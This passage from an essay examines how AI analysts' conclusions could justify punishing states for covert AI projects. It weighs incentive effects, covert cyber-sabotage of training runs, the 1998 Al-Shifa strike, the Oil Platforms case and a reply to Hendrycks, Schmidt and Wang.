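Suppose an accuser relying on an AI analyst punishes 50% of cheating states and 5% of innocent ones, so that cheating raises a state's risk of punishment by 45 percentage points. If the accuser starts acting on weaker conclusions and these figures rise to 60% and 25%, it punishes more cheats, but cheating adds only 35 points of risk. States would then have less reason to comply.

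An opaque conclusion is most likely to go unchallenged when it is used to justify covert sabotage. A government that corrupts a training run by cyberattack may never have to justify the attack publicly, and if it targets the wrong building, the victim may notice only an unusual number of hardware faults. A mistaken cyberattack does less harm than a mistaken missile strike, so the required probability that the target is a covert project is lower. But secrecy also excludes outsiders who might catch an error, so the agency would need internal reviewers with the authority to stop the operation.

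A state that openly carries out a strike has to give reasons for it. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. American officials said that a secretly collected soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. The United States never let independent laboratories test the sample, the UN didn't investigate despite Sudan's request, and some American officials later doubted the evidence. Even if the sample did contain the chemical, the United States couldn't show others that it had been right to destroy a supplier of medicines.

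A strike on a data centre would face a further legal obstacle. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack. Training a model in breach of an agreement is not an armed attack, so even perfect proof of a covert project would not establish a right of self-defence as the court has understood it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would probably answer that states will act anyway if they think their survival is at stake. Then the AI's conclusion would serve only to convince the attacker, and an attacker that acted on 83% confidence would still hit a cold store about one time in six.
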